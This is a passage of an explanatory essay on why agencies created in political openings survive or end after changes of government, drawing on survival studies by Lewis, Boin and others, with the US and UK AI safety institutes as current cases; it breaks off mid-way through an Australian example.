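# Whether institutions created in a political opening survive a change of government, from the EPA to the AI safety institutes

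## What a political opening creates, and what counts as survival

Governments create many of their institutions in bursts. A disaster, a scandal or a new technology draws public attention to an issue while officials who want to act are in office, and within a year or two there are new agencies, rules and official guidance. After later elections, people who had no part in founding these institutions decide what happens to them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator created in 1970, still exists after several administrations that wanted to shrink it. But the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972, closed in 1995, the year a new majority took over Congress. In 2023 and 2024, the American and British governments created institutions for artificial intelligence (AI), including institutes that test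 advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. A different party has since come to power in both countries.

### Political openings

A political opening is a short period in which attention, events and willing officials make new institutions possible. Students of public policy usually call it a policy window, a term from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains them for researchers who want to apply his framework. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and worked-out solutions, which people inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The political stream holds the conditions that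 affect officials' willingness to act, such as the public mood and the party in office. When a window opens, policy entrepreneurs (people who invest time, energy and money in a change they want) can join the streams by showing that their preferred solution addresses the current problem.

Attention to a crisis fades before anyone can design an institution from scratch, so governments tend to adopt what somebody drafted before the crisis and what officials have the power to do at once.

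Kingdon's scheme describes openings better than it predicts them. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited his book or the standard handbook chapters on the framework, but only 334 that said in their abstracts that they applied it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms but define them differently. The scheme's list of events that open a window also matters a great deal for what happens after an institution is founded. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists a new problem or a new definition of one, a change in the national mood, and a change of administration or parliament. An election that removes an institution's founders is therefore another opening, and this time the institution's opponents have the solution ready. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) write in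 *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that a shift in political priorities changes how an organisation's routine performance is seen, and that an incoming majority can use the moment to end the defeated government's favourite projects.

Sociologists who study protest developed a related idea, political opportunity. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, Eisinger (1973) studied 43 cities to see which features of the political environment went together with protest against city institutions, agencies and officials. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, credit Eisinger with the first explicit use of the framework. They describe its premise as the idea that protest outside political institutions depends closely on the ordinary politics inside them. Doug McAdam's 1982 book on Black insurgency in the United States applied the same reasoning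 to the rise and decline of the civil rights movement. According to the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi, Sidney Tarrow's 1983 version divided opportunity into three parts: how open formal political access is, how stable political alignments are, and whether potential allies are available and how they are disposed. In 1989 Tarrow added conflict within and among elites.

This literature has the same weakness as Kingdon's, since results vary with how a researcher defines opportunity. But Tarrow's list is still useful for thinking about a new agency. Access can close again, political alignments can settle against the agency, and its allies can lose office or interest. Every item on the list describes conditions outside the agency when it was founded, so they may not hold under the next government.

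### Why such bodies are exposed later

The clearest historical test is the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Boin and colleagues traced all 63 federal organisations of any size that date from his first term, between 1933 and 1936, and describe them as "hastily conceived and heavily targeted". The eight that rested on an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the other 55.

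The gap is large, but it is based on few cases, and legal form may not explain all of it. Boin and colleagues also identified eight organisations whose purpose was emergency relief, and these lasted 8.1 years on average. If the relief organisations and those created by executive order were largely the same, many of them may have closed because the emergency had passed. Still, there is reason to expect organisations created by order to close sooner. A government in a hurry prefers an order to a statute because it needs no vote in the legislature, and the next government can reverse it just as quickly.

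A new body's risk of closure also depends on who supported and who opposed its creation. Lewis (2002) argues in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that the coalition that founds an agency continues to protect it, while opponents who failed to stop its creation try to destroy it when they get the chance. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the US Department of Agriculture. Its cotton price forecasts had irritated members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi, which touched on race, had irritated Southern conservatives. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had also opposed it consistently. When the Eisenhower administration came in, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other services in the department.

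Good performance protects an agency less than one might expect, because the parties judge performance by what they already think of the agency. In 1950 and 1951 congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced lending by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender to business. Both parties accepted the finding, but Lewis recounts that the Democrats proposed putting the corporation under a single administrator and requiring its loans to serve the public interest, while the Republicans proposed abolishing it.

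Institutions also end for reasons other than political hostility. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the New Deal organisations that ended did so while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress. Some had finished their work, some had been made irrelevant by the war, and others had a design that the party had reconsidered. A hostile successor, meaning a later government or legislative majority that opposed a body's creation or purpose, raises the risk of termination, but showing that hostility ended a particular body requires evidence about that body.

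### Five measures of survival

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress listed three science agencies of the Interior Department for elimination. Lewis reports that the Bureau of Mines disappeared, along with its personnel and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, the third agency on the list, carried on as it had since 1879. Whether the National Biological Service survived depends on the measure. At least five are in common use, and writers often don't say which one they are using.

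The simplest measure of survival is legal existence, meaning whether the statute, order or ministerial decision that established the body is still in force. It is also the measure that most often misleads, because a law can remain in force for decades after the body's last employee has left.

Money and staff are better measures of an agency's survival than its legal existence. In the United States, the law that establishes an agency is separate from the appropriation, the annual law that lets it spend, so Congress can stop the spending without changing the establishing law. The Bureau of Mines ended this way when Congress denied it an appropriation. Boin and colleagues note that the dismantling took three months and that more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. Vacant leadership posts matter too, because an agency without a head often cannot sign or decide anything.

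Mission means the tasks and priorities that the body's political superiors set for it. Comparing the founding document with the current one shows whether these have changed. Published output is what outsiders receive, such as reports, test results, standards and rules. Output lags behind events, since a body can spend a year after a cut releasing work it finished beforehand. A fall in publications also does not always mean that the body is doing less, because some of its work may have become confidential.

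Continuation elsewhere, or functional survival, means that the work goes on in the same organisation or in another. This outcome is common. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the old transport regulator, it created a Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to take over its remaining functions. Lewis nonetheless argues that such moves matter, because an office's place in the hierarchy, its number of political appointees and its distance from the White House all affect the policy it produces. The same work may therefore produce a different result after a move.

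A hypothetical case shows how an institution can survive by some measures and not others. After a bridge collapses, a parliament passes a statute creating an Office of Bridge Safety, whose 60 engineers must inspect bridges and publish a yearly list of the unsafe ones. A party hostile to the office wins the next election but lacks the votes to repeal the statute, so it cuts the office's appropriation until only four people remain. They publish no list, although the statute still requires one. Meanwhile, the transport ministry hires 30 of the dismissed engineers, who continue inspecting bridges. The office still exists in law and its official mission is unchanged, but it fails on money and staff and on published output. About half of the inspection work continues elsewhere, without the public list that gave it influence.

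That office is an example of disablement, in which a body exists in law but lacks the money, staff or leadership to do its job. Suppose instead that the new government had kept all 60 engineers but renamed the office and assigned them to speed up permits for new bridges. The budget would look healthy, but nobody would be doing inspections. That is repurposing, which keeps a body but changes its name, mission or priorities. Neither version of the office has undergone termination, the formal end of a body.

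### Lewis's rule for termination

Counting terminations across hundreds of agencies requires a rule that does not depend on judging each case afresh. Lewis started with the agencies listed as ended after 1933 in an appendix to the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's handbook. He removed those that had only changed their names or had moved intact into a larger agency. In his data, an agency has ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. Some staff and functions persist after such a triple change, but in Lewis's view the agency has lost its organisational identity.

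He treats births similarly, counting an agency as new only if it has a new name and functions that differ from those of any existing agency. The National Archives and Records Service of 1949 qualifies because it had a new name, a new location and new responsibility for federal records, although it kept much of the character of the older National Archives Establishment. The Social Security Administration became independent in 1994 and took on some new duties, but it does not count as a new agency because it kept its name.

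A change of name alone does not count as the death of an institution. A minister can order one quickly, without changing the staff, legal powers or budget. Governments rename offices to claim credit for them, to tidy an organisation chart or to signal a change of direction that may not follow. If each renaming counted as a death, the data would reflect how often governments rename offices. Lewis also requires a change of location and function, which limits his count to cases where more than the name has changed.

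The rule misses the outcomes that the bridge office illustrates. It counts a body as surviving if it stays where it is while its mission changes completely, and Lewis himself notes that the share of terminated agencies could be higher if such deep changes were counted as terminations. The US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 without leaving its parent agency, would count as a survivor whether or not its work changed. The rule also misses disablement, because an agency with an intact statute and no staff has not formally ended. Lewis also left out programmes and offices too small for the *Manual*. A young unit inside a larger bureau may well be too small, in which case his results apply to it only by analogy.

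Boin and colleagues define termination differently from Lewis. They asked whether an organisation had a new name, a new organisation chart and new leadership, and they counted any merger or split as a termination. An office that a larger agency absorbs whole can therefore count as terminated in their data but surviving in Lewis's, so the two studies' termination rates cannot be compared without adjustment. Like Lewis, they do not count a change of name alone as a termination.

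### The AI institutions of 2023 and 2024

Three of the four creations below belong to the US Department of Commerce. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed the reporting rule, and its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), houses the other two.

| Creation | Date | Legal basis | Government that inherited it |
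|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful AI models (BIS) | October 2023 (order); September 2024 (proposed rule) | Executive order that invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Second Trump administration, January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute (NIST) | November 2023 | Decision of the Commerce Department; no statute of its own | Second Trump administration, January 2025 |
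| AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance (NIST) | January 2023 | Instruction to NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | Second Trump administration, January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Government decision; no statute | Labour government, July 2024 |

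## How often agencies end after power changes hands

Political scientists long believed that government agencies are rarely abolished. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. According to Boin and colleagues, Kaufman found that about 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared by 1973. Lewis reports the same work as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or about 6%. The two accounts are consistent if only about 180 of the 421 agencies existed in 1923, since 27 is 15% of 180.

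Comparing the agencies that existed at two dates misses any that opened and closed in between. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal jobs programme for young men, ran from 1933 to 1942, so it existed at neither date. An agency that one government founded in 1950 and the next closed in 1955 would also be missing. Kaufman looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Boin and colleagues add that many of these agencies performed core functions of the state, which governments seldom give up. Kaufman admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

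### Lewis's estimates

Lewis built a data set that includes short-lived agencies. It covers agencies in the *Government Manual* that were created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies, and records when each one began and ended. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended, which is 59%, although the article reports 62%.

A simple percentage counts an agency founded in 1950 the same as one founded in 1995, which had only two years to fail. Lewis therefore counted agency-years, one for each year an agency existed. The Office of Technology Assessment, for instance, contributes 23 of the 6,550 in the data set. The average hazard rate, the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, was about 3.8%.

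To see what raises or lowers the hazard rate, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers also use to compare patients' survival. It assumes that all agencies share an underlying hazard, which may vary with age in any way, and that each circumstance multiplies this hazard by a fixed factor:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying hazard at age t. Each x equals 1 if a particular circumstance, such as an unfriendly president, applies and 0 if it does not. Each b is the coefficient for that circumstance. A positive coefficient raises the hazard, a negative one lowers it, and a coefficient of zero leaves it unchanged.

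The method compares each agency that ended with every agency still operating at the same age. If the agencies that ended had unfriendly presidents more often than the others did, the coefficient for an unfriendly president is positive. Agencies still operating in 1997 are included in every comparison up to the age they had reached, so Lewis did not have to guess when they would end.

Lewis finds that an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, raises the hazard of termination by 67% (coefficient 0.52). Unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and Congress, roughly doubles the hazard (coefficient 0.67). When different parties share power, an agency's defenders are more likely to control at least one branch. Creation by statute roughly halves the hazard (coefficient −0.73), partly because only the legislature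 can repeal a statute. Kaufman had found no difference between statutory agencies and others.

A change of majority in the House of Representatives had little clear effect by itself. It mattered when the presidency also changed hands and one party's full control gave way to the other's. Lewis says such a complete turnover raises the hazard of termination by 236%, but the coefficients he prints appear to imply more. They come from a second version of his model, which adds a term for complete turnover. The three significant coefficients correspond to separate increases of 51%, 75% and 112%. Lewis seems to have added these percentages, which total about 238%, but effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying all four relevant factors, including a slight reduction for the House, gives a hazard nearly five times as high, an increase of about 385%. The effect looks smaller in Lewis's survival curves,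 where agencies that faced complete turnover were about 20% less likely to survive ten years and 25% less likely to survive thirty.

Political change still mattered when Lewis replaced party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative presidents and House members were. A large ideological shift in the White House since an agency's founding raised its hazard of termination by 46%, while a similar shift in the House raised it by only 4%. War had a larger effect than either, because presidents reorganise the government to fight. The hazard in wartime was about 2.6 times the peacetime rate.

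### A worked example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a statutory body has a 1% chance of ending each year under a friendly president and divided government. If an unfriendly president then takes office and the president's party controls Congress, that chance rises to about 3.3% a year, because the coefficients 0.52 and 0.67 sum to 1.19 and e^1.19 is about 3.3.

The −0.73 does not apply to a body without a statute, so the sum rises by 0.73 to 1.92. Since e^1.92 is about 6.8, the hazard is 6.8% a year. A body's chance of surviving a four-year presidential term is (1 − h)⁴, where h is the yearly hazard, because it has to survive each of the four years.

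| Legal basis | President and Congress | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Friendly president, divided government | 1.0% | 96% |
| No statute | Friendly president, divided government | 2.1% | 92% |
| Statute | Unfriendly president, unified government | 3.3% | 87% |
| No statute | Unfriendly president, unified government | 6.8% | 75% |

Losing both protections makes an agency almost seven times as likely to be terminated in any year, but three out of four such agencies would still exist at the end of the term.

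The US AI Safety Institute matched the bottom row in January 2025. It had no statute of its own, it had begun under a Democratic president, and Republicans now held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They had already held the House when the institute began in November 2023, so Lewis's extra effect for complete turnover would not apply. But his model has a separate coefficient of 0.38 for any Republican president, which would raise the 6.8% to about 10%.

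These numbers illustrate the direction and rough size of the risk, but they are not a forecast for the institute, because Lewis's data exclude units that small. He also left out research bodies such as the National Institute of Mental Health, so he might have excluded the institute for that reason too, since it tests and studies AI models.

### Age and money

Lewis's model left open whether agencies become safer as they grow older. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that they do, because they build alliances with the groups they serve. Other theorists argue that agencies become more vulnerable with age, because politicians protect them as well as they can at the start and the coalition behind them later breaks up.

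Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern. A politician who creates an agency does not know how often it will fail or defy her. She learns from scandals and disasters, which are rare, so learning takes time. They describe what she has learned with a running score:

S(t) = z₀ + Z(t) − kt

Z(t) is the total loss the agency has caused by age t, k is the rate at which an average agency causes losses, and z₀ is a starting value. The score rises when the agency causes losses faster than average, and the politician closes the agency the first time the score crosses a threshold. She cannot easily recreate a closed agency, so she benefits from waiting for more evidence. This makes the threshold higher than the direct cost of closing it.

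The hazard should then start low, since a new agency has had little time to do damage. It should rise as the worst agencies become apparent and fall once most of the remaining ones have proved tolerable.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a revised version of Lewis's data that excluded agencies meant to be temporary. Of 398 agencies, 227 had ended, and the median lifespan was 12 years. An agency's risk of ending peaked at about five years in a smoothed graph. In a model that estimated each year of age separately, it peaked at year two or year five, which were statistically indistinguishable. The models included changes of party control, so the peak does not simply reflect the election that usually falls in an agency's first few years.

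The evidence that the hazard declines later is stronger than the evidence that it rises early. The hazard at five years was clearly higher than at several ages after eight, but its difference from the first year was only just significant at the 10% level. For a body founded in late 2023, the second to fifth years run from late 2024 to late 2028, nearly the same period as the presidential term that began in January 2025.

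Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. A deficit about $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a roughly one-third lower hazard of termination. Closing an agency costs money at first, though politicians usually present it as a way to save. The government must pay severance, move staff and often buy the consent of the agency's supporters, and the programmes usually continue elsewhere. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the mid-1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary cited an earlier Congressional Budget Office study of similar proposals, which had found savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating her office and staff.

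The finding on deficits is less certain than the one on party control. Governments with money to spend may create large new agencies that absorb smaller ones, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four law-enforcement agencies. Terminations would then be more common when budgets are healthy, for reasons unrelated to the cost of closure. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies each year, the effect shrank in all three of their main models and was no longer statistically significant in the Cox model.

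### Features at birth and later changes

If an agency's design protects it, founders could build one that their opponents cannot easily destroy. Boin and colleagues could test this with 63 New Deal organisations because all of them began under the same president, during the same crisis and with the same party in control of Congress. By 2007, 16 still existed. Just over half of the 63 had lasted 12 years or less.

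The effects of several design features reversed as organisations aged. Having a board or commission at its head raised an organisation's risk of being abolished for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Independence from existing departments followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. Founders who choose an independent commission may therefore improve its long-term prospects but make its early years riskier.

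Creation by law had no statistically significant effect on survival once Boin and colleagues controlled for other features. Nor did creation by executive or departmental order, even though organisations created that way had much shorter lives on average. These results do not refute Lewis, because only 47 organisations ended and the fullest model uses those endings to estimate 20 coefficients, which leaves little power to detect anything but large effects.

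Boin and colleagues concluded that founders might do better to give an organisation room to adapt. Boin, Kofman and colleagues later tested the effect of adaptation in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (2016), which followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which ended. The researchers counted each purpose that an agency added to or removed from its mission statement in the *Government Manual*. Forty-two agencies never changed their missions, and 13 did so at least 20 times.

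Mission changes had no significant effect overall, but their timing relative to new legislation about the agency did. In the two-year version of the model, agencies that changed their missions before such legislation had about four times the hazard of termination of others. Those that changed in the same year had almost nine times the hazard, and those that waited and then followed the legislation had about an eighth. The team advises agencies to wait for the legislature to act before changing their missions.

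That advice goes further than the evidence. A mission change counted as early only if legislation followed it, so the agencies with the high hazard may already have been in trouble with Congress and trying to save themselves. Early changes were also rare, occurring in around 1% of agency-years. The study's findings on resources and law are easier to interpret. Agencies in the bottom quarter by budget had more than three times the hazard of those with larger budgets. Each step down a four-point scale of legal origin, from an act of Congress to a departmental or military order, multiplied the hazard by nearly 1.6.

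### Britain

The American findings suggest that British agencies should be at greater risk of closure. Britain has no separately elected president who could block a government with a majority in the House of Commons, so an incoming party could close its predecessor's agencies almost at will.

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) studied 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They found that a change of governing party had no effect on the risk of termination. Right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones, and high public debt also raised the risk, especially under the left.

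Their explanation for the bodies that last longest is that they make government promises credible. An investor in a water company wants to know that the rules on prices will not change after the money is spent. Ministers can promise this but may later find it convenient to break the promise, so they hand the decision to a regulator such as Ofwat, which oversees the water industry in England and Wales. Investors would take the closure of the regulator as a sign that the promise no longer holds. Consistent with this, bodies that existed to make regulation credible were less likely to end than others. The same was true of non-ministerial departments, which have no minister at their head, and of executive non-departmental public bodies, which tend to be larger and more expensive to dismantle than advisory ones.

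*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) reached a different result for executive agencies, which Greasley and Hanretty had excluded. These agencies carry out government tasks under closer ministerial control. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when an agency attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to end than those that met them, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

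The two British studies are compatible. A minister can win attention by reorganising work already under departmental control, and may want to do so even when the previous minister came from the same party. Closing an independent regulator has drawbacks for any government. The UK AI Safety Institute began inside a government department and without regulatory powers, so the findings on executive agencies are the closer comparison, although it was not formally an executive agency.

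### Where the studies conflict

| Study | Bodies | Effect of political change on the hazard | Effect of legal form or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, 1946–1997 | Unfriendly president raises it by about 67% | Statute roughly halves it |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of those agencies | Unfriendly president raises it by about 62% | Statute cuts it by about 65% compared with an executive order |
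| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, to 2007 | Unfriendly House raises it; no clear effect of the president | No significant effect of creation by law |
| Boin and colleagues | 142 independent US agencies, 1933–2011 | Unfriendly president lowers it by 58% | Weaker legal origin raises it |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | No effect of a change of party | Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments last longer |
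| James and colleagues | UK executive agencies, 1989–2012 | Ministers end agencies that earlier ministers created | Financial autonomy gives some protection |

Findings conflict most sharply on whether an agency is more likely to end under a president from a different party than its founder. Lewis found that it is, but in a robustness check on the 142 independent agencies, Boin and colleagues found that the hazard of termination was less than half as high under such a president.

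The results probably differ because the studies cover different periods. The 142 agencies include many New Deal and wartime bodies, such as the Office of Censorship (1941–1945) and the Office of Price Administration (1941–1946), which closed under the Democrats who had created them. These closures make agencies seem more likely to end under friendly presidents. Lewis's data begin in 1946, so they leave out almost all such bodies. The check on the 142 agencies also did not control for unified government, which was normal in the 1930s and early 1940s. Lewis's estimate is probably the better guide for bodies that were meant to be permanent and were not created to deal with a war or depression.

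The two studies may disagree about public finances partly because they measure them differently. Carpenter and Lewis used the yearly budget balance, whereas Greasley and Hanretty used total debt as a share of the economy. A government with a sudden deficit may be unable to afford to close agencies, while one with years of accumulated debt may want to show voters that it is making cuts. Neither study tests this explanation.

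The studies agree more on legal form. The New Deal study is the only American one since Kaufman's in which a stronger legal basis did not clearly help, and it is also the smallest. Carpenter and Lewis separated agencies created by departmental order from those created by executive order, which is useful for units like the US AI Safety Institute. The departmental agencies had a hazard about a third lower than the executive-order ones. A statutory agency's hazard was still only about half that of a departmental one, so the worked example's gap between a statute and no statute holds for a unit that a department set up itself.

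### What termination data miss

Some endings in these data involve little loss of work, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four agencies. Boin and colleagues suggest that Lewis's definition may overstate mortality for similar reasons.

Some researchers avoid the problem by studying programmes instead of agencies, as Berry, Burden and Howell do in *After Enactment: The Lives and Deaths of Federal Programs* (2010). A programme can end while the agency that ran it continues, or move to another agency when its old one closes, so findings about programmes do not apply directly to agencies.

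The data also leave out failed attempts to abolish agencies. Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the Departments of Education and Energy in the 1990s, but Lewis's model treats those years like any other years of survival. Yet when closure seems likely, staff may leave and managers may avoid controversial work, even if the agency survives.

For anyone interested in hostile successors, the most serious gap in the data is disablement, where an agency is left unable to function while it still formally exists. Carpenter and Lewis name the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, as possible examples. They left such cases out because they thought they were rare, often led to formal termination anyway, and would probably follow a similar pattern. But data that record only formal endings cannot show how rare disablement is. Opponents who lack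 the votes to repeal a statute also have a reason to cut the agency's budget instead, so the statistics may make statutes look more protective than they are.

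## Legal form: who can undo a body, and how a statute can be bypassed

A body's legal form determines who must agree to close it. If a minister set it up, the next minister can close it alone, but if the legislature set it up, a majority of legislators must vote to close it, and in the United States the president must normally sign the bill too. This explains much of Lewis's finding that a statute roughly halves the risk of termination. But a government that lacks the votes to repeal a statute can still dismiss the body's staff, withhold its money or leave it under a temporary head. The second Trump administration did all three in 2025 and 2026.

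### Six legal forms

The table lists the American forms from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Legal form | Who creates it | Who can undo it | Steps | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental decision | Head of a department or agency | Any successor in the post | A new decision | A day |
| Executive order | President | Any later president | A new order | A day |
| Proposed rule | Agency | The same agency | A notice of withdrawal, or no further work | A day |
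| Final rule | Agency, using powers from a statute | The agency, Congress or a court | A new rule after public comment, a vote soon after the rule appears, or a lawsuit | A year or more for the agency, a few months for Congress |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress and the president | Repeal, which usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate | Months or years, if ever |
| Statute with its own funding | Congress and the president | Congress and the president | The same, and the yearly spending bills do not control its money | Months or years, if ever |

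An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. A later president can amend or revoke it by issuing another, as Thrower notes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*. Yet about three-quarters of the orders issued since 1937 have never been revoked. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how long presidential policies last, Trump revoked eleven of Barack Obama's orders and amended two when he took office in 2017. Obama had rescinded nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and Bush had revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year. Trump's first revocations covered about 4% of the more than 270 orders Obama signed.

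Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis, as Lewis did, to study executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She found evidence that an order's lifespan depends both on its own features and on later changes in the political climate. Orders were more likely to be revoked after the presidency passed to the other party. Those issued when the president's opponents controlled Congress lasted longer, perhaps because a president who expects resistance writes a more moderate order. However, a single order by President Reagan in 1986 revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders, about 23% of all the revocations in the data, and Thrower's main effects weaken when she leaves that order out.

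Many orders also deal with routine matters that no later president cares about, which lowers the average. An order that created a controversial body is therefore at greater risk than the average suggests.

Revocation can also come too late to change anything. In 2015 Obama recalled some kinds of military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the government had already destroyed much of the equipment, and some of the vehicles in Michigan had ended up as targets at a National Guard facility. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model of another way an order can last, in which the order strengthens the groups that benefit from it and their influence then softens the opposition. The model cannot establish how often this happens.

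Final rules are harder to undo because an agency must usually publish its plan to repeal one, take public comments and give reasons that a court will accept. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. A proposed rule has no such protection, and the Commerce Department's AI reporting requirement was still a proposal when the government changed. A final rule is easier to cancel if an agency finishes it late in a president's term, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives a new Congress a limited time to cancel recent rules by simple majority. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

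### Money and the statute

Repealing an agency's statute requires the agreement of the committees that write its governing law, the committees that control spending, majorities in both chambers and the president (Lewis 2004, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*). Opponents of an agency created by executive decision need to persuade only the president to close it.

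Cutting the agency's money is easier. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. But budget bills passed through a procedure called reconciliation need only a simple majority. So do bills that cancel money Congress has already approved, if the president proposes the cancellation under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A party with 51 senators can therefore cut an agency's funds deeply even if it lacks the votes to abolish it.

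The 1974 act also limits a president's power to cancel spending alone. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend large sums it had appropriated. A president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a proposal and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does not agree by then, the president must release the money. But most appropriations expire on 30 September, the end of the financial year, so a president who sends the proposal in late August can hold the money until it expires, even if Congress never votes. Critics call this a pocket rescission, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers it illegal.

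### Can founders bind their successors?

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) argued that a coalition in power designs agencies that are hard to control because it fears losing the next election. Its supporters also offer less support for a policy that may disappear in two years. The coalition therefore makes the agency independent, gives its leaders fixed terms and writes detailed instructions into the law.

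*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, begins with a bargain among the House, the Senate and the president. The three may fail to agree on a new policy even if they all prefer it to the existing one, because each of them, especially the president, could change how it works once it is law. A promise not to interfere is not very credible when their aims differ. Detailed statutes and required procedures make the promise credible by removing the means of interference.

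Lewis objected to both theories. Protective structures are useful only if they last, and a new majority can change the law that created them. The elections that the founders want protection from can also give their opponents the power to remove that protection. In his earlier article, Lewis had pointed out that if agencies end easily and often, their design may not matter at all.

To find out, Lewis compared the lifespans of 416 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He used a model that estimates how long an agency lasts:

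ln(T) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + σε

T is the agency's lifespan, each x marks a feature, as in his Cox model, and σε is random variation. Because the model predicts the logarithm of T, a feature with coefficient b multiplies the expected lifespan by e^b. The multipliers below follow from his coefficients.

| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Lifespan multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
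| Outside the White House's normal budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Leaders have fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limit on members from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Led by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

Insulated agencies lasted longer. An agency outside the White House's normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20% for others. A commission without other protections was less durable than an agency with a single head. But for a commission that also had fixed terms and a limit on members from one party, the three coefficients add up to 0.90, which implies a lifespan about two and a half times that of an ordinary agency.

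Lewis thinks the difficulty of passing laws explains only part of this. He argues that insulated agencies also make policies that most of Congress can accept. The political position of the median member of Congress changes slowly, while the president's can change a lot in one election. An agency that the president cannot easily redirect therefore tends to stay close to what Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to abolish it.

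As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football." But as president in the 1940s, he complained that transport policy was incoherent and came to favour a single department.

Lewis's finding that insulated agencies last longer is better supported than his explanation for it, which rests on indirect evidence. He had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed that insulated agencies were closer to the middle of Congress. His best evidence is that fixed terms and party limits lengthen an agency's life even though neither makes closure legally harder. But the result for fixed terms is weakly significant, and only 23 agencies had party limits.

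### Australia after the 2013 election

Both theories suit the United States, where several institutions can block a repeal. In a parliamentary system with two main parties, the winning party can usually pass whatever it likes. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994, according to Lewis, that politicians in such systems therefore rely less on legal structure. Instead, they provide benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries to organise, so that a later government would lose votes by reversing the policy.

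Australia lies between the two cases. A government needs a majority only in the House of Representatives to hold office, but the Senate can reject its bills. The Senate's voting system usually leaves smaller parties with the deciding votes. In 2011 and 2012 a Labor government created several climate institutions. In September 2013 the conservative Coalition, led by Tony Abbott, won office after promising to abolish most of them.

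The Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, had no statute. The new government took office on 18 September and closed the commission the next day. Its members soon started a private successor, the Climate Council, with donations from the public. The council continued part of the work but had no official standing.

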